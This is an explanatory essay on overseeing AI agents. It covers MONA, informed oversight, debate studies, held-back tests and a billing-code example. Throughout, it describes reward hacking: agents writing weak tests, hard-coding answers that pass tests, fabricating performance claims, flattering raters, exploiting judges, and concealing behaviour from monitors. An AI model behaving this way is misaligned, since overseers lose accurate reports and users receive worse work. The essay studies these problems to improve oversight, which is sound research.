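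Trying to improve the forecasts by checking what each step actually leads to can undo the protection. On the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanging copy of the model finish each case and used its result as the approval for the summary. The agent's summaries began to influence the copy's decisions, which again depended on nationality.

Better prediction can cause the same problem without any simulation. A prediction market might correctly forecast that a loan summary will lead to a high score without revealing to the overseer that the score depends on nationality. The danger comes from an overseer who foresees the high score but not how the agent will get it. Filan pointed out that an overseer who has no idea the cheat will work does no harm, and neither does one who fully understands it. Lindner thought a person who imagines the steps in between was unlikely to foresee the score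 but miss the method, but agreed that this could happen with a prediction market.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns a stored answer, which the researchers discouraged separately by penalising long programs. Flattery can also earn a good rating in a single answer, so MONA would not have fixed the GPT-4o update.

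MONA adds no latency after training, but training needs a judgement on every step. If an evaluator takes two minutes per step, a 20-step task needs 40 minutes of evaluation, so a reward model would usually have to do most of it. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. They wanted to prepare for agents whose plans people can't evaluate. Lindner said the most important missing evidence was a realistic demonstration.

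### The informed oversight problem

An evaluator needs to know enough to judge even a single step. Suppose the coding agent reports that its change makes a program 30% faster. The agent may have measured this or made it up. Even an evaluator who is a far better programmer can't tell which from the report, and making up the number takes less work.

Christiano gave the name **informed oversight** to the problem of rewarding an agent properly when the agent has relevant information that the overseer lacks. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an agent produces an output y, whose real value to the overseer is U(y), and receives a reward B(y). Maximising the reward is safe if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, meaning the agent can't predict where the overseer will be wrong. Even an overseer more intelligent than the agent may fail this test, because the agent knows how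 it produced the output.

Adding a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's rating favors honesty only if the bonus exceeds the drop in rating from revealing a flaw, a difficulty Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. Suppose an evaluator would rate a code change 0.9 without knowing about a flaw in it and 0.4 after reading an honest explanation. If the honest explanation adds a bonus of 0.3, the agent gets 0.7 for honesty and 0.9 for silence. A bonus above 0.5 would reverse this, but the evaluator can't base the bonus on a flaw they don't know about.

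### Debate and the single adviser

Another approach gives the evaluator help from a second AI system that has an incentive to expose flaws. In **debate**, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong.

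In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. Each person judged whether a claim was true, discussed it with GPT-4o over three rounds, then judged it again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
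|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The single adviser was persuasive whichever side it had to argue. When it argued for the right answer, 75% of participants who had started with a wrong one switched to it. When it argued for a wrong answer, 51% of those who had started with the right one abandoned it. People abandoned correct answers less often after a debate, at least if they accepted the scientific consensus. That group switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

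Advice also made some people more confident without making them more accurate. Among participants who accepted the consensus but were wrong both before and after the advice, confidence rose by 20% with a single adviser and about 10% with debate. Participants were overconfident with either kind of help, especially when they were more than 80% sure. The checklist display for Magentic-UI also raised people's confidence in wrong answers.

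*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives weaker support to debate than its title suggests. It included five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and each participant read only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but was roughly unchanged with a single adviser (51% before, 49% after).

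But these participants had started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would give the final score a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%. This is good evidence that the participants improved, but not that they ended up better than chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but this increase was far from statistically significant. The result was clearer when several people's judgements were combined by weighted voting, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65%.

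Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer who replaces the human judge with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will help the model too.

In both studies, the AI systems had not been trained to win these debates. Once developers reward them for winning, they may learn which false arguments people believe. Carro and colleagues describe mixed results from recent work on debate training. In one study, it reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another, it improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

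Critiques, in which an AI system lists possible faults in a piece of work, need similar caution. A critic working alone, like the single adviser, could talk an evaluator out of a correct judgement. But a critic of code can point to a line and suggest an input that makes it fail. The evaluator can try that input, which gives much better evidence than a persuasive paragraph about COVID-19.

Debate is slow. Sessions in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes each, so collecting 20,000 judgements would take nearly 3,700 hours. Developers would have to save debate for difficult or important cases, or train a reward model on a small number of its verdicts.

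### Checks kept out of training

Developers cannot judge from approval alone whether either approach has worked, because approval can rise while true quality falls. They therefore need a **held-back check**, a measure of quality that is not used in the reward.

The good tests in the MONA coding experiment were a check of this kind. Without them, ordinary training would have appeared to work better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows the same divergence in training on whole conversations. The reward model's score kept rising, while performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, improved and then declined. The policy had learned to exploit the reward model with habits such as asking several questions at once.

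Goodhart's law applies to a test used as a reward, because training favours any way of raising the score, including exploiting the test's flaws. A test held back from training may have just as many flaws, but training does not push the model to exploit them. A penalty for moving away from the starting model slows the exploitation of a rewarded test, but cannot reveal whether it is happening. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to conceal the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

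For the same reason, developers shouldn't simply add a failed check to the reward. They can use the failure to find out what went wrong, change the training, and test the new model with a fresh check. A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog similarly separates training signals from checks. It lists human preferences and other signals for training the model, then relies mainly on alignment audits at several points in the process.

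Keeping a test out of the reward doesn't protect it forever, because developers also use test results to choose between models. Suppose a held-back test has 400 coding tasks, and every version of an agent would really pass 70% of tasks like these. Each version's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. If the versions' scores vary independently, the winner's expected score depends on how many versions the developers try:

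| Versions tested | Expected score of the winner | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 70% |
| 100 | 75.7% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 77.4% | 70% |

The whole improvement is luck, and the score would fall back to 70% on a new set of tasks. Selection can also favor versions that benefit from real flaws in the test. Suppose one version in 100 has a habit that adds ten points to its score without making its code better. A developer who tests a single version has a 1% chance of getting one with this habit. Among 100 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one has it, and that version will usually score highest. This is best-of-n selection again, with the held-back test in place of the reward model.

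Developers can slow this down by using larger tests, checking results less often, and saving one test for the final decision. Using four times as many tasks would halve the variation due to luck but would not remove a flaw that all the tasks share. Eventually developers need new tests, which take skilled labour to write. Developers also give up whatever the agent could have learned from the old tests.

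### One large code change

Suppose developers are training an agent to make changes like replacing a company's billing code, which takes 20 steps and produces 3,000 lines. In one attempt, the agent writes weak tests early on, and its finished code ignores refunds.

With MONA, an evaluator or reward model rates the tests when the agent writes them, before there is any code to pass them. Weak tests then earn less, and the agent gets no later reward for having made its own job easier. But if the tests omit refunds and the evaluator doesn't think of them either, the tests may still look thorough. The agent may also learn not to propose a better design for the billing system if the evaluator would find it unfamiliar.

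A debate could direct the evaluator to the line that handles refunds. The opposing system might suggest a test with a charge and an equal refund, which the evaluator could run in a minute. This is probably the best way to find a specific fault in 3,000 lines, but it depends on one of the systems detecting the fault. A debate about the overall quality of the change would be much harder to settle, and the evaluator might confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

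A held-back test that includes a refund would fail within seconds, without using an evaluator's time. It would catch the error whether the agent had cheated, misunderstood or forgotten, but only if someone had thought to test refunds. If the developers can use only one of these methods, they should probably choose held-back tests. Without those tests, they would have no way to know whether step approvals or debates had improved the billing code or only its ratings.
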